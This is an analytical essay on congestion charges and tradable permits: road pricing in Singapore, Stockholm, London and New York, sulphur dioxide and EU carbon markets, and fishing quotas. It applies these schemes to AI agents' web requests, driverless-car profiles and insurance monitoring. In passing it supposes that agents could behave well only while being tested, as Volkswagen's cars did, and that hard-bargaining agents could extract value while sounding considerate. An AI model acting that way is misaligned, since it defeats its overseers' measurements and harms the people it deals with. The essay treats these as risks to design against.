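Singapore was the first city to charge for congestion. From June 1975, most drivers needed a paper licence costing S$3 a day to enter the centre between 7:30 and 9:30 a.m. Traffic entering during those hours fell by about 44%. However, many drivers waited until 9:30, and within two months the government extended the restriction to 10:15. In 1988, morning traffic was still about 31% lower than before the scheme, although Singapore had many more cars by then.

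Electronic gantries replaced the paper licences in 1998 and charge drivers each time they pass under one. According to the Manhattan Institute, the government reviews the rates every three months and aims for speeds of 45 to 65 kilometres an hour on expressways and 20 to 30 on other main roads. Like Ethereum's base fee, the charge rises or falls until traffic reaches a target.

Stockholm tested its charge from January to July 2006. Drivers paid 10, 15 or 20 kronor, depending on the time of day, each time they crossed the inner-city boundary in either direction on a weekday, up to 60 kronor (then about $8) a day. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (Prajapati, 2026) reports, in a review of earlier research, that traffic across the boundary fell by roughly 20% and that the reduction continued after the charge became permanent. Much of the traffic returned when the trial ended and disappeared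 again when the charge came back in August 2007, which is unusually good evidence that the charge caused the reduction.

London has charged a flat daily fee for driving in its centre since February 2003. The fee began at £5 and has been £18 since January 2026. In the first year, about 18% fewer vehicles entered and delays fell by about 30%. Within five years, delays had returned to roughly their level before the charge, even though fewer vehicles were entering than before it. Transport for London, which runs the scheme, blamed roadworks and its own decision to give more road space to buses, cyclists and pedestrians. Traffic would probably have been even slower without the charge.

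### Opinion and the courts

Public support for congestion charges has often risen after they were introduced. In Stockholm, support rose from 36% before the trial to 66% a year later, according to figures that Cook and colleagues cite, and city residents narrowly backed the charge in a referendum. Support in London rose from about 40% to a little over half. London extended its zone westwards in 2007, but the mayor, Boris Johnson, scrapped the extension at the end of 2010 after most respondents to a consultation opposed it. Singapore's government introduced its scheme without a vote.

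In New York, 29% of residents supported the toll in December 2024. A Siena College poll the following March found that about a third of voters statewide wanted to keep it and 40% wanted to end it. Voters in the city were more favourable.

The toll has also survived a series of lawsuits. In February 2025 the federal government, which had approved it months earlier, told New York to stop collecting it. The state refused, the MTA sued, and in March 2026 federal judge Lewis Liman ruled in the MTA's favour. The government appealed to the Second Circuit in June. *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (Colon, 2026) reports the government's newest argument, that an agency may reverse an approval it has already given. In July, the same court rejected claims by two suburban counties that the toll was discriminatory and restricted the right to travel, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid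 To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*.

New York was still collecting the toll at the end of November 2026, and the court had not decided the federal appeal (Meyer and Colon, 2026, *MTA Lawyer To Judge*). Ten days earlier, the MTA's lawyer had pointed out to the court that the federal transport department was now offering grants for projects that included congestion pricing.

### Where fewer cars save little time

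Drivers can respond to a charge without much benefit to anyone. The economist Gabriel Kreindler showed this in an experiment with about 500 commuters in Bangalore, India, reported in *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing* (2024). The commuters' phones recorded their trips, and he deducted charges from prepaid accounts he had given them. Some paid more per kilometre if they set out at the busiest times. Others paid a fee if they drove through a small area on their usual route, and could avoid the fee by taking a longer route.

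The commuters responded by changing their departure time or route. Kreindler used their choices to estimate how much they valued their time and how much they disliked travelling earlier or later. He then simulated the best possible peak-hour charges for the whole city. In the simulation, travel times fell only slightly, and commuters gained little once he had subtracted the inconvenience of travelling at other times.

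The main reason was that delay in Bangalore rises roughly in a straight line with traffic, so another car adds about as much delay to each trip on a busy road as on a quiet one. Suppose 110,000 cars travel in one hour and 90,000 in the next, and a charge persuades 10,000 drivers to switch to the second hour. If delay rises in a straight line, the switch reduces total delay by only 1%. If it rises with the fourth power of traffic, as in the engineers' formula, total delay falls by 9%. In both cases, 10,000 drivers have to travel at a time they like less.

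The shape of the curve matters just as much when a charge removes trips. With 10% fewer cars, each remaining driver's delay falls by 10% on a straight-line curve and by 34% on a fourth-power curve. Cook and colleagues found steep curves on many of New York's roads, which explains how a modest fall in traffic produced a noticeable rise in speed. But in the first version of their study, speeds rose by over 5 miles an hour more on the Queensboro Bridge than in the Holland Tunnel, although traffic fell by a similar amount on both.

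There is also a limit to how much any toll can raise speeds. Average speeds in Manhattan's zone are below 15 miles an hour even at 3 am, when there is very little traffic to remove.

### Paying to enter or paying to drive

New York's toll is simple to collect but only loosely related to the harm each vehicle does. Komanoff estimates that each minute a car drives in the zone delays other vehicles by a combined two minutes. Half an hour of driving delays them by an hour in total, worth $40 at the value of time Cook and colleagues use. The driver pays $9 whether they drive there for ten minutes or all day. A delivery van can enter once and then spend hours stopping on busy streets.

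Taxis, Ubers and Lyfts account for nearly half the miles driven in the zone but pay only a small surcharge on each trip. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that this makes the scheme unfair and ineffective, because most of the burden falls on drivers of private cars, which make up a minority of the zone's traffic.

Komanoff would replace the old and new surcharges on these trips with a charge for each minute in the zone: 15 cents for a taxi and 30 cents for an Uber or Lyft. In his model, this would raise as much money but increase the gain in speed from 4.3% to 6.4%. Raising the car toll from $9 to $12 would increase the gain only to 5.8%. These are forecasts by an advocate of the idea, but the reasoning is sound, because a per-trip surcharge gives passengers no reason to prefer a short ride through the zone to a long one. Hasan's flat fee for sending an agent to browse has the same fault.

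### Charging agents as cities charge cars

A toll camera records where and when a vehicle passed but not why, so a driver pays the same for an urgent trip as for a pointless one. No city charges drivers for being selfish, so a driverless car on its most assertive profile also pays the same as one that lets everybody merge.

The success of road charges therefore supports charging agents by the request, the trip or the minute of computing. It does not show that anyone could charge for an instruction to "negotiate hard", because that instruction produces no visible event like a car crossing a line. Where an agent's harm does come from visible acts, the authority can charge for those acts without knowing the agent's setting, and a user who chooses a more demanding setting pays more because the agent does more.

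Bangalore's lesson also applies to shared computer systems, where the congestion curve can be very steep or almost flat. Suppose a charge cuts requests to the earlier booking site, which can handle 100 a second, by 11%, the same proportion by which traffic fell in New York. If the site was receiving 95 requests a second, the average request would take about 0.065 seconds instead of 0.2. If it was receiving 50, the time would fall only from 0.020 seconds to 0.018, which would hardly be worth the cost of collecting the charge.

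Software can respond to a price much more consistently than people can. Few people would think about a charge of a tenth of a cent, but an agent could check it before every request, so small charges may affect agents more than they affect drivers. This depends on the agent's user or supplier paying the charge, and on somebody having told the agent to save money.

The same responsiveness could cause sudden rushes. In New York, entries to the zone jump just before the peak toll begins at 5 am and again when it ends at 9 pm, and Schmidt found that both jumps persisted. Pandit (2025) found a shift only at 5 am in *Behavioral Responses to Time-Varying Congestion Pricing*, but used data on visits to businesses, which are less direct than vehicle counts.

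A peak price could lead agents to send all their delayed requests at the moment it ends. Suppose 15 of the booking site's 95 requests a second come from agents whose work can wait, and the site charges a peak price between 8 pm and 9 pm. If those agents hold their requests for the hour, 54,000 arrive together at 9 pm. People's requests keep coming at 80 a second, so the site needs 45 minutes to clear the backlog. Someone who opens a page just after 9 pm waits nine minutes, compared with a fifth of a second if there had been no charge.

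Singapore has dealt with a milder version of this problem. Some drivers used to speed up or slow down near the gantries to avoid a higher rate, so in 2003 the government began to phase in large changes over five minutes. Agents could easily wait five minutes, so a website would do better with a price that rises as soon as requests arrive. Agents would then have a reason to spread their requests out. Identical agents might still all move at once, as Ezaki and colleagues saw when almost all of their agents changed roads every day.

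A charge on agents might also win less public support than Stockholm's did. People there could see that the streets were emptier, but hardly anyone would notice a page loading a seventh of a second faster.

Even the site's owner might find it hard to tell whether the charge was working. Speeds in Manhattan were changing by 5% a year before the toll, which was enough to hide much of its effect. AI use is growing far faster. The number of tokens OpenRouter handled each week grew about 32% a month on average between December 2024 and March 2026. If agents' requests to a website grew at that rate, the growth would cancel out an 11% cut in less than two weeks. The owner would need to compare the site with similar sites without a charge, as Cook and colleagues compared New York with Philadelphia and Boston.

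## Tradable permits: limiting the total instead of setting a price

A charge makes requests more expensive but leaves their number up to users, so fast growth can soon undo its effect. A permit scheme fixes the number, so if more people want to send requests, the price of a permit rises and the traffic stays the same. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) traces the idea to John Dales, who proposed tradable pollution permits in 1968. Four years later, David Montgomery proved that every pollution tax has an equivalent number of permits, assuming the authority knows all the costs and benefits.

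### How cap and trade works

The authority first sets a cap, the total amount of the activity it will allow in a period, and creates that many permits. It then auctions them or gives them away. *AI Cap-and-Trade* explains two common rules for free permits. Under grandfathering, each company gets permits for a share of its past use, so one that used to send 1,000 requests a day might get 900 permits. Under benchmarking, each company's allocation is its output multiplied by a standard rate. If the standard is 5 requests per booking, a company that makes 200 bookings gets 1,000 permits, however many requests it sends.

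The companies can then trade permits. At the end of the period, each company hands over one permit for every unit it has used, and the authority checks the records and fines any company that has too few. Most schemes also let companies save unused permits for later, which is called banking.

Suppose a price-comparison company and a travel company each send a website 1,000 requests an hour, and the authority wants to cut the total from 2,000 to 1,800. Each request cut, up to 200 per company, would cost the price-comparison company 1 cent, because its checks often find nothing new, and the travel company 3 cents. If both have to cut 100 requests, the cuts cost them 100 cents and 300 cents, or 400 cents in all.

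Now suppose the authority gives each company 900 permits and lets them trade. The price-comparison company sells 100 permits to the travel company at 2 cents each and makes all 200 cuts itself, at a cost of 200 cents. The website gets the same relief, but the cuts cost half as much. Both companies gain, because the price-comparison company covers the cost of its cuts by selling permits, and the travel company spends 200 cents on permits instead of losing 300.

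A charge of 2 cents a request would produce the same cuts. But if the authority misjudged the companies' costs, it might charge 0.9 cents and get no cuts, or charge 3.1 cents and get at least 400. With permits, the authority can be sure of 200 cuts without knowing either company's costs.

### When a limit is safer than a price

Certainty about the total is not always worth having. If holding back turns out to cost more than the authority expected, a charge leads users to hold back less than it wanted, while a limit makes them hold back the full amount at great expense. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which mistake does more damage:

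Δ ≈ (σ² / 2C″²) × (B″ + C″)

Δ is the expected gain from setting a price instead of a limit. σ² is the variance of the marginal cost of holding back, which measures how wrong the authority's estimate of that cost may be. C″ is how fast that marginal cost rises as users hold back more. B″ is how fast the marginal benefit to other people changes, and it is negative because each further cut helps them less. A price is better if the marginal cost rises faster than the marginal benefit falls, and a limit is better if the marginal benefit falls faster. A larger σ² makes the choice matter more but does not change which method is better.

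Suppose the authority estimates that agents should hold back 100 requests a minute, because at that level holding back one more would cost users 10 cents and spare other people 10 cents of harm. This marginal cost to users rises by 0.1 cents with each request held back, and the authority's estimate of it is equally likely to be 2 cents too high or 2 cents too low. If the authority charges 10 cents per request, agents will hold back 80 requests a minute when costs are higher than estimated and 120 when they are lower.

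If the benefit of a further cut falls by only 0.02 cents with each cut, the formula gives 200 × 0.08, so the charge is better by 16 cents a minute. If it falls by 0.5 cents, the formula gives 200 × −0.4, so the limit is better by 80 cents a minute. When costs are high, the charge saves users 220 cents by letting them skip 20 cuts. Skipping those cuts does 204 cents of harm to other people in the first case and 300 cents in the second.

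The booking site described earlier has both kinds of harm at different times. A moderate error in the charge hardly matters when the site is quiet, but near capacity it could stop the site from working, so a limit is safer then.

Weitzman's formula assumes that surprises about costs are unrelated to surprises about harm. But on the day concert tickets go on sale, holding back costs users more and each extra request does more harm. In the gentle example, suppose that whenever costs are 2 cents higher or lower than expected, the benefit of a cut differs by 1.5 cents in the same direction. The charge then does worse than the limit by 14 cents a minute.

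However, Weitzman noted that the choice between limiting the total and setting a price stops mattering if the authority can adjust continually and people respond at once. A website that raises its price every few seconds comes close to this, though a power station cannot. Permits are therefore most useful where the price cannot be adjusted to the load that quickly.

### Sulphur dioxide: cheap cuts, then no market

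Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations causes acid rain. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes the first large permit market, which the United States created by law in 1990 to reduce these emissions. It began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest generating units. From 2000 it covered about 3,200 units and capped their emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. The government gave nearly all the permits away. Companies had to monitor emissions continuously and faced a $2,000 fine for each ton they emitted without a permit, so almost all of them complied.

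Power stations' emissions fell 36% between 1990 and 2004, even though they generated 25% more electricity from coal. Estimates of the market's savings range from 15% to 90% of the cost of conventional rules, depending on which rules the researchers compared it with. Cheaper rail freight, rather than the market, accounted for about a third of the early cuts, because it made it worthwhile to bring in low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana.

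Trading also increased damage to health, which the savings figures leave out. In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2018) estimated that in 2002 the scheme cost companies $200 million less than a uniform standard with the same total emissions. But they also estimated that damage to health was $2.1 billion higher than it would have been without trading. Power stations in the West had sold permits to power stations in the more crowded East, where each ton of sulphur dioxide harmed more people but required the same number of permits.

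The market collapsed because the law did not let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lower the cap, even though researchers knew by the early 2000s that fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide were killing people. In 2005 the agency instead issued a rule requiring companies in many states to hand over extra permits for each ton they emitted. Permit prices rose above $1,200 that year and were still high when EPA's *2006 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2006) cleared at $860.07.

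Several states and power companies sued. In July 2008 a court struck the rule down, partly because each state must avoid polluting its neighbours' air, and unlimited trading between states could not guarantee that. The permit price fell from $315 to $115 in one day. New rules then set limits state by state, and hardly anyone needed the national permits. In EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2025), one bidder bought all 250,000 permits for a cent each. EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026) received no bids.

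Emissions did not rise again, and by 2010 they were down to 5.1 million tons, far below the cap. But a company that had spent heavily on cleaner equipment so it could sell its spare permits would have lost much of the income from those sales because of a court case.

### Carbon permits in the European Union

The European Union (EU) has run a carbon market since 2005, in which power stations, factories and other emitters need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide. In *Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues found that the market led manufacturers to cut emissions by 14% to 16%, with no detectable fall in their economic activity and no sign that they had moved polluting work to unregulated firms. The study compared regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones, using data from 1996 to 2012, according to a summary of the same title by the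 investment firm Mirova.

The market achieved this despite having far too many permits. The EU had fixed the total in advance, and then the 2008 financial crisis reduced production and emissions. By the end of 2012, companies held 1.75 billion unused permits, more than the scheme's emissions in all of 2025. The price was well below €10 a tonne in 2015 (Budín, 2026, *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*).

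Since 2019, a reserve has automatically removed some of the surplus. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) describes the rules. If more than 1,096 million unused permits are in circulation, the EU withholds 24% of that number from the next year's auctions. If between 833 million and 1,096 million are in circulation, it withholds the excess over 833 million. If fewer than 400 million are in circulation, it releases 100 million from the reserve. The EU also cancels permits in the reserve above 400 million, and had cancelled 3.2 billion by the end of 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*.

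The EU carbon market still had 1,023 million unused permits at the end of 2025, so the EU is withholding 190 million over the 12 months from September 2026. Sandbag's *EU ETS review impacts on the market balance* (2026) put the surplus at 1.7 times a year's emissions, but it also counts permits in the reserve and other funds.

EU carbon permits now cost enough to matter, but their price is volatile. *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), a report by the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, gives an average price of €74 a tonne for 2025. The price reached €90 in January 2026 and fell to €64 by March, as war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices and traders waited for changes to the rules. In July the European Commission proposed tightening the cap more slowly. OPIS's *EU ETS Proposal Softens Carbon Cap Cuts* reports that the cap would fall by 3.7% a year from 2031, instead of 4.4%, and by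 only 1.7% a year from 2036.

An authority that capped agents' requests would find it much harder than the EU did to choose a total years ahead. If it expected traffic to grow and a new data feed then made most requests unnecessary, the permits would be worthless. If it expected steady traffic but requests grew as fast as AI use has lately, the permits would soon be too expensive for most people.

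### Fishing quotas

Many countries limit the total catch of a species and divide it into quotas that fishing companies can sell. In 2008, Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham compared more than 11,000 fisheries and found that those with tradable quotas were about half as likely to have collapsed by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch had fallen below a tenth of its past peak.

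It is less clear that trading protected the fish. Governments did not assign tradable quotas to fisheries at random, and a strictly enforced limit might work as well without trade. Timothy Essington's 2010 study of North American fisheries found that tradable quotas made catches steadier but did not consistently increase the number of fish.

Ownership of tradable permits often becomes more concentrated. After the American fishery for surf clams and ocean quahogs adopted tradable quotas in 1990, the number of boats fell by more than half within a few years. This was partly an intended gain, since there had been far more boats than the catch required, but it also left fewer owners with the right to fish. To limit such concentration, Iceland now bars any company from holding more than 12% of its national quota.

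Quotas can also fail when nobody knows how many fish there are. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) cite a later paper in which Weitzman showed that a tax on the catch is better in that case. As fish become scarce, each one costs more to catch, so in a bad year a taxed fleet will stop earlier than a fleet with quotas, which may keep fishing until it has filled them.

New Zealand partly solved this problem in 1990 by turning its fishing quotas into percentages of a total that it could change each year. Its first quotas, issued in 1986, were fixed weights of fish, so the government had to buy some back whenever it wanted a smaller catch. A website could likewise issue permits for 1% of its available capacity, so that it could handle a server failure without breaking its promises to permit holders.

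### What could be traded

A permit market needs a measurable unit and a known list of participants. Each unit should also cause about the same harm no matter who uses it, because trading moves permits between users.

| | Measurable unit | Known participants | Same harm from every user |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests to one website** | Yes, in the site's records | Only if agents identify themselves | Roughly, at any one time |
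| **Slots on a busy road** | Yes, one vehicle passing a camera | Yes, from number plates | Roughly, for vehicles of similar size |
| **Aggressive negotiations** | No | No | No |

Requests come close to meeting all three conditions if each permit is for one site and one short period. A permit valid at any site would repeat the mistake in the sulphur dioxide market, since holders could use it where the queues are worst. A permit valid all day has a similar fault, since everyone could use theirs in the busiest minute. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that when activities are not close substitutes, fixed limits on each can work better than letting people trade one for another. Requests also differ in the work they cause, so searching a whole database should take more permits than loading a single page.

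Tradable permits suit road slots best. On Pigou's two roads, the authority would issue 500 permits each morning for the narrow road. Each permit saves its user half an hour, so if everyone values an hour at $20, permits will sell for $10, the same as the correct toll. If the value of an hour rises to $30, the permit price will rise to $15 and there will still be 500 cars, whereas a toll left at $10 would let in 667. Singapore has run a related scheme since 1990, selling a fixed number of certificates that people need to own a car, though it limits the number of cars, not where they go.

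It is unclear what a permit would allow in a negotiation. An agent like "Therapist 2.0" could take as much as possible from the other side while sounding considerate, without its user ever buying a permit. The harm also depends on the opponent, as in the earlier $40 deal.

Trading permits for hard bargaining could make things worse. Most of what a hard bargainer gains comes from the counterparty, so the permits would tend to go to the users who could take the most from other people. By contrast, a power company pays more for an emissions permit when its emissions are expensive to cut, which has little to do with how much harm they do.

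### A cap on computing

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, proposes a permit market for the power that large AI companies use to run their models for customers, which is much easier to measure. Training new models would be exempt, because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap there would hold back research. Companies would get their permits free, to keep them from moving abroad to avoid the cost, and could sell any they did not need or save them for later. The aim is to cut emissions and give small, efficient companies a new source of income.

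In the paper's model, a company weighs the better results from more computing against a cost of *a* per unit. Without permits, it uses (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) units, where *k* describes how quickly the benefit of extra computing declines. A permit price of *b* raises the cost per unit to *a* + *b*. If *k* is 1 and a permit costs as much as the computing, the company uses 29% less computing.

But the model takes the permit price as given, and the price depends on how scarce permits are. Bornstein and Bedi would allocate permits by benchmarking, measuring output by the amount of computation. A company that did twice as much computing would therefore eventually receive twice as many permits. If it was exactly as efficient as the benchmark, these would cover all its extra use, and it would have no reason to compute less. The scheme would still reward companies for using less power per computation,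 but it would cap the total only if the authority kept tightening the benchmark fast enough to offset growth.

Because the proposal limits computing rather than conduct towards other people, a harsh agent that does little reasoning would need hardly any permits. A charge on computing has the same weakness.

### Buying permits to keep others out

Anyone may bid in the sulphur dioxide auctions (EPA, 2026). EPA's *2011 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2011) lists a bid of $25 each for 40 permits from a student environmental group in Tampa, when others were selling for 16 cents, and a bid for 100 permits from an "Acid Rain Retirement Fund". A group that buys a pollution permit and never uses it makes the air a little cleaner, but leaving website permits unused wastes useful capacity, and the buyer may be doing it to shut out competitors.

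Suppose a ticket site allows 80 requests a second, or 4,800 in the first minute of a sale, and sells the permits for 1 cent each. A reseller could buy them all for $48, use 500 and have the sale to itself for a minute. If it makes $20 on each ticket, three extra tickets would cover the cost. Rivals who expected this would bid up the price, but it would then depend on the value of excluding other people, which can far exceed the cost of the delay.

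Large companies can also distort the price without trying to exclude anyone. In 1984, the economist Robert Hahn showed that a company big enough to move the permit price will do so to its own advantage, unless it starts with exactly as many permits as it would use in a competitive market. If it has more, it will sell too few to keep the price up, and if it has fewer, it will buy too few to keep the price down. This could easily happen with agents, because a handful of AI companies would probably buy permits for millions of users.

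A few buyers can dominate a permit market without manipulating it. Ten bidders bought almost 90% of the permits the EU auctioned in 2025, though the scheme covers over 10,000 installations. Many of those bidders were buying for other companies, and ESMA found no significant problem with the market's integrity. Some markets also employ a monitor, such as Potomac Economics (2026), which checks Massachusetts' carbon permit auctions and later trading for anti-competitive conduct. A website could cap each owner's holdings, as Iceland does, and cancel any permit its holder does not use within a few seconds, so that the next agent in the queue could take the holder's place.

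### Fake accounts and padded records

A power company cannot invent a power station to collect more free permits, but anyone can open more agent accounts to do so. Suppose a site divides 100,000 free permits a day equally among 1,000 accounts, so each gets 100. If a user with one account opens 1,000 more, each account gets 50, and that user collects 50,050 permits, slightly more than everyone else combined. If permits sell for 1 cent each, the user gains about $500 a day, so opening the extra accounts is profitable if each costs less than about 50 cents a day to run.

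Grandfathering avoids this because the number of accounts doesn't affect how many permits a user receives, but it gives users a reason to send requests they don't need. If permits equal 90% of last year's requests, every ten pointless requests sent this year will add nine permits next year. An authority can prevent this by using records from before it announced the scheme, although companies that started later would then receive no permits.

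Selling the permits removes both problems, because a buyer pays the same for 1,000 permits whether through one account or a thousand. If the permits were free, the authority would have to check who owns each agent. It could do this by tying each agent to a verified legal owner, as researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed for agent markets generally.

### When algorithms trade the permits

Agents would have to do most of the trading themselves. European exchanges handled 4.4 million trades in carbon permits in all of 2025, while a site that receives 80 requests a second gets 6.9 million requests in a single day. A permit for the next ten seconds would also expire before someone who takes a minute to decide could use it.

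Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that markets run by agents could crash suddenly, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have sent American share prices sharply down. They suggest giving agents a separate currency so that trouble in their markets would be less likely to spread to the wider economy.

Permit prices could also rise suddenly. Suppose many agents follow the rule "if the price is rising, buy now before it gets worse". A trader could buy a few thousand permits quickly, wait for those agents to push the price up further, and sell to them at the higher price. Nobody has tested this with permits, but the agents in the experiment with two identical roads crowded together in much the same way.

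The website could limit such swings by promising to sell extra permits at 3 cents and to buy them back at half a cent. Traders could not then push the price above 3 cents or shut others out by hoarding, because anyone could buy from the site. This combines a limit with a price. Weitzman points out that a well-chosen combination can always do at least as well as either alone, since an authority could set it to act as a pure price or a pure limit. However, the site would have to stop selling extra permits once it reached capacity, and refuse further requests whatever their senders offered to pay.

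## Charging by setting, by behaviour or by harm

An authority could base a charge or permit scheme on each choice of a self-favouring setting, each action the agent takes, or each loss that other people suffer. For a driverless car, the charge might be $1 for every day on the most assertive profile, 5 cents each time the car forces its way into a gap, or the full cost of any crash it causes.

| Charge base | Who can observe it | What checking costs | How a user could avoid paying |
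|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting** | The company that runs the agent | Little for a menu option, much more for written instructions | Get the same result with different words or another model |
| **Behaviour** | Websites, road operators and insurers | A meter or tracking device, and some loss of privacy | Disguise the agent, or behave well only while someone is measuring |
| **Harm** | The victim, if they notice | An insurance claim or a lawsuit | Be hard to trace, or have too little money to pay |

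A daily fee for a profile gives passengers no reason to hold back once they have paid it, and the fee is the same on an empty road as in a jam. Suppose each pushy merge saves the passenger 6 seconds and delays the drivers behind by a total of 9 seconds. If those drivers value an hour at $20, the charge for each merge should be 5 cents. The merge is worth 3.3 cents to a passenger who values an hour at $20 and 6.7 cents to one who values it at $40, so only the second would pay for it.

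### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) explored a dial that passengers would set before a journey to decide how much weight a driverless car gives their lives, compared with other people's, if a crash becomes unavoidable. In its simplest form, the dial has three positions. An altruistic car always sacrifices its passengers to save others, an egoistic car always saves its passengers, and an impartial car gives everyone's life equal weight.

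In the continuous version, the user divides a weight of 1 between the passenger and the third party. The car multiplies each person's weight by their risk of death and takes the course with the lower total. Suppose the passenger's weight is 0.95 and a pedestrian's is 0.05. Driving straight on will certainly kill the pedestrian, while swerving has a 10% chance of killing the passenger. Driving on scores 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and swerving scores 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, so the car drives on. It would swerve only if the passenger's risk were below about 5.3%. With four passengers all facing the same risk, the threshold falls to 1.3%.

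Contissa and colleagues argue that egoistic settings should bring a higher insurance premium, or less cover, because they put third parties at more risk. They don't say how much higher the premium should be. Suppose one car in a million faces this exact choice each year, and society values a life at $10 million. The setting then costs pedestrians an average of $10 per car each year, but is worth only $1 to the passenger. A $10 charge would deter anyone who valued their own life at less than $100 million.

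An insurer, however, would charge far less than $10, because it pays only up to the limit of the policy. With a limit of $100,000, the setting adds 10 cents a year to the insurer's expected costs, and a 10-cent premium would deter hardly anyone. Reducing the cover would leave even less money for the pedestrian's family.

A dial's setting is at least easy to check, because the car can record it. The insurer would need that record for every trip, since users could change the setting at any time, for example when a child is on board.

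A charge might also apply to only part of the dial. Contissa and colleagues expect the law to limit how selfish a setting can be, and think a manufacturer whose dial allowed an illegal setting would be liable along with the user. Within the limit, users who put their own lives first might escape criminal punishment, because the law often excuses people who harm others to save themselves from immediate danger, but they might still have to pay compensation. Other writers would prefer one compulsory setting for every car.

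### Tesla's "Mad Max" profile

Tesla lets drivers choose how assertively its Full Self-Driving software drives, although no carmaker appears to sell an ethical knob. The software steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, but a person must supervise it. In October 2025 it had a new profile called "Mad Max", which Tesla said offered "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than its "Hurry" profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Some drivers reported that their cars could exceed the speed limit in this mode. Tesla reposted a message recommending it to anyone "running late".

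That month the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, asked Tesla for information about the profile. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, quoted the agency as saying that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving the car and obeying traffic law. So a driver who picks Mad Max may get a speeding ticket, but if nobody crashes, neither the driver nor Tesla pays for the delay and risk the profile imposes on others.

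NHTSA had just opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. On 3 December it sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a long list of questions that cover red lights, wrong-way driving, lane use and railway crossings but do not mention Mad Max.

NHTSA asked for 33 facts about each incident, including the software version and whether the owner had bought the software, subscribed to it or was on a free trial. The list omits the driving profile, though the vehicle logs that NHTSA also requested may show it in individual cases. The agency asked for total mileage by type of purchase, but not by profile. With mileage by profile, it could have compared violations per mile in Mad Max with those in gentler profiles, a comparison that anyone setting a charge would need.

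A company that doesn't answer risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million. NHTSA gave Tesla an extra month for the mileage figures, and Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, reported a further extension in February 2026. The agency does not appear to have published any finding about Mad Max since.

Tesla's software can also drive too fast without anyone asking it to. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that the system frequently exceeded the limit and tried to overtake cyclists where this is illegal. Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition over claims that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. A charge for speeding would apply whatever the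 cause, including misread signs, which a charge for the user's choice of profile would not correct.

### Charging for how people drive

Car insurers have charged for behaviour for years. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied more than a million customers of a large American insurer in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months to record mileage, night driving, high speeds and hard braking. The insurer gave them an average discount of about 5% for joining, then adjusted their later premiums according to how they had driven. Those who finished saved a further 7% on average, though a bad driving score could bring a surcharge.

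Jin and Vasserman compared each monitored driver's insurance claims during the monitored half-year with that driver's later claims, and used unmonitored drivers to allow for general trends. Drivers made 23% fewer claims in the monitored half-year. The researchers estimate the reduction would have been about 30% if the device had been in place for the whole period.

The improvement ended when the monitoring did. This improvement accounted for 64% of the difference in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers, and the rest arose because safer drivers were more likely to volunteer. The scores also reflected lasting differences between drivers. In the following six months, the fifth of drivers with the best scores made 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, while the fifth with the worst scores made 40% more.

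Only 10% to 20% of the insurer's new customers completed the monitoring programme. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver disliked being monitored as much as losing $93. The programme still left drivers and the insurer better off by a combined $13 a year per driver. Compulsory monitoring might do less good, because the drivers who declined the programme may have been less able to improve their driving.

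An agent already keeps digital records, so monitoring it continuously could cost much less than fitting a device to a car. Occasional checks would be risky, because software can behave differently during a test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them.

A charge on behaviour also has to fall on the right car. When an assertive car cuts in, the driver behind has to brake hard, and a device that counts hard braking would record this against the driver behind. Insurers can tolerate such errors if their scores predict claims well on average. A corrective charge would need a record of which car caused the braking, perhaps from the cars' own cameras.

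Nine of the ten largest American car insurers offer some form of monitoring, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*. People who sign up for an optional programme typically get 10% or 15% off straight away, though some insurers could later raise their rates.

### Half price when the software drives

In January 2026, the American insurer Lemonade began offering Tesla owners in Arizona 50% off every mile driven by Full Self-Driving, and it planned to add Oregon in February. With the owner's permission, Lemonade gets the mileage directly from Tesla's data service. Customers on its pay-per-mile policies pay a base rate plus a few cents a mile, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026*. If the rate is 6 cents a mile, the mileage charge for a 20-mile trip falls from $1.20 to 60 cents when the software drives.

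Tesla's own insurance company gives a much smaller discount. Electrek reports that owners who use the software at least half the time get at most 10% off, and only on certain parts of the policy. Tesla also scores customers on hard braking, aggressive turning, unsafe following distances and late-night driving.

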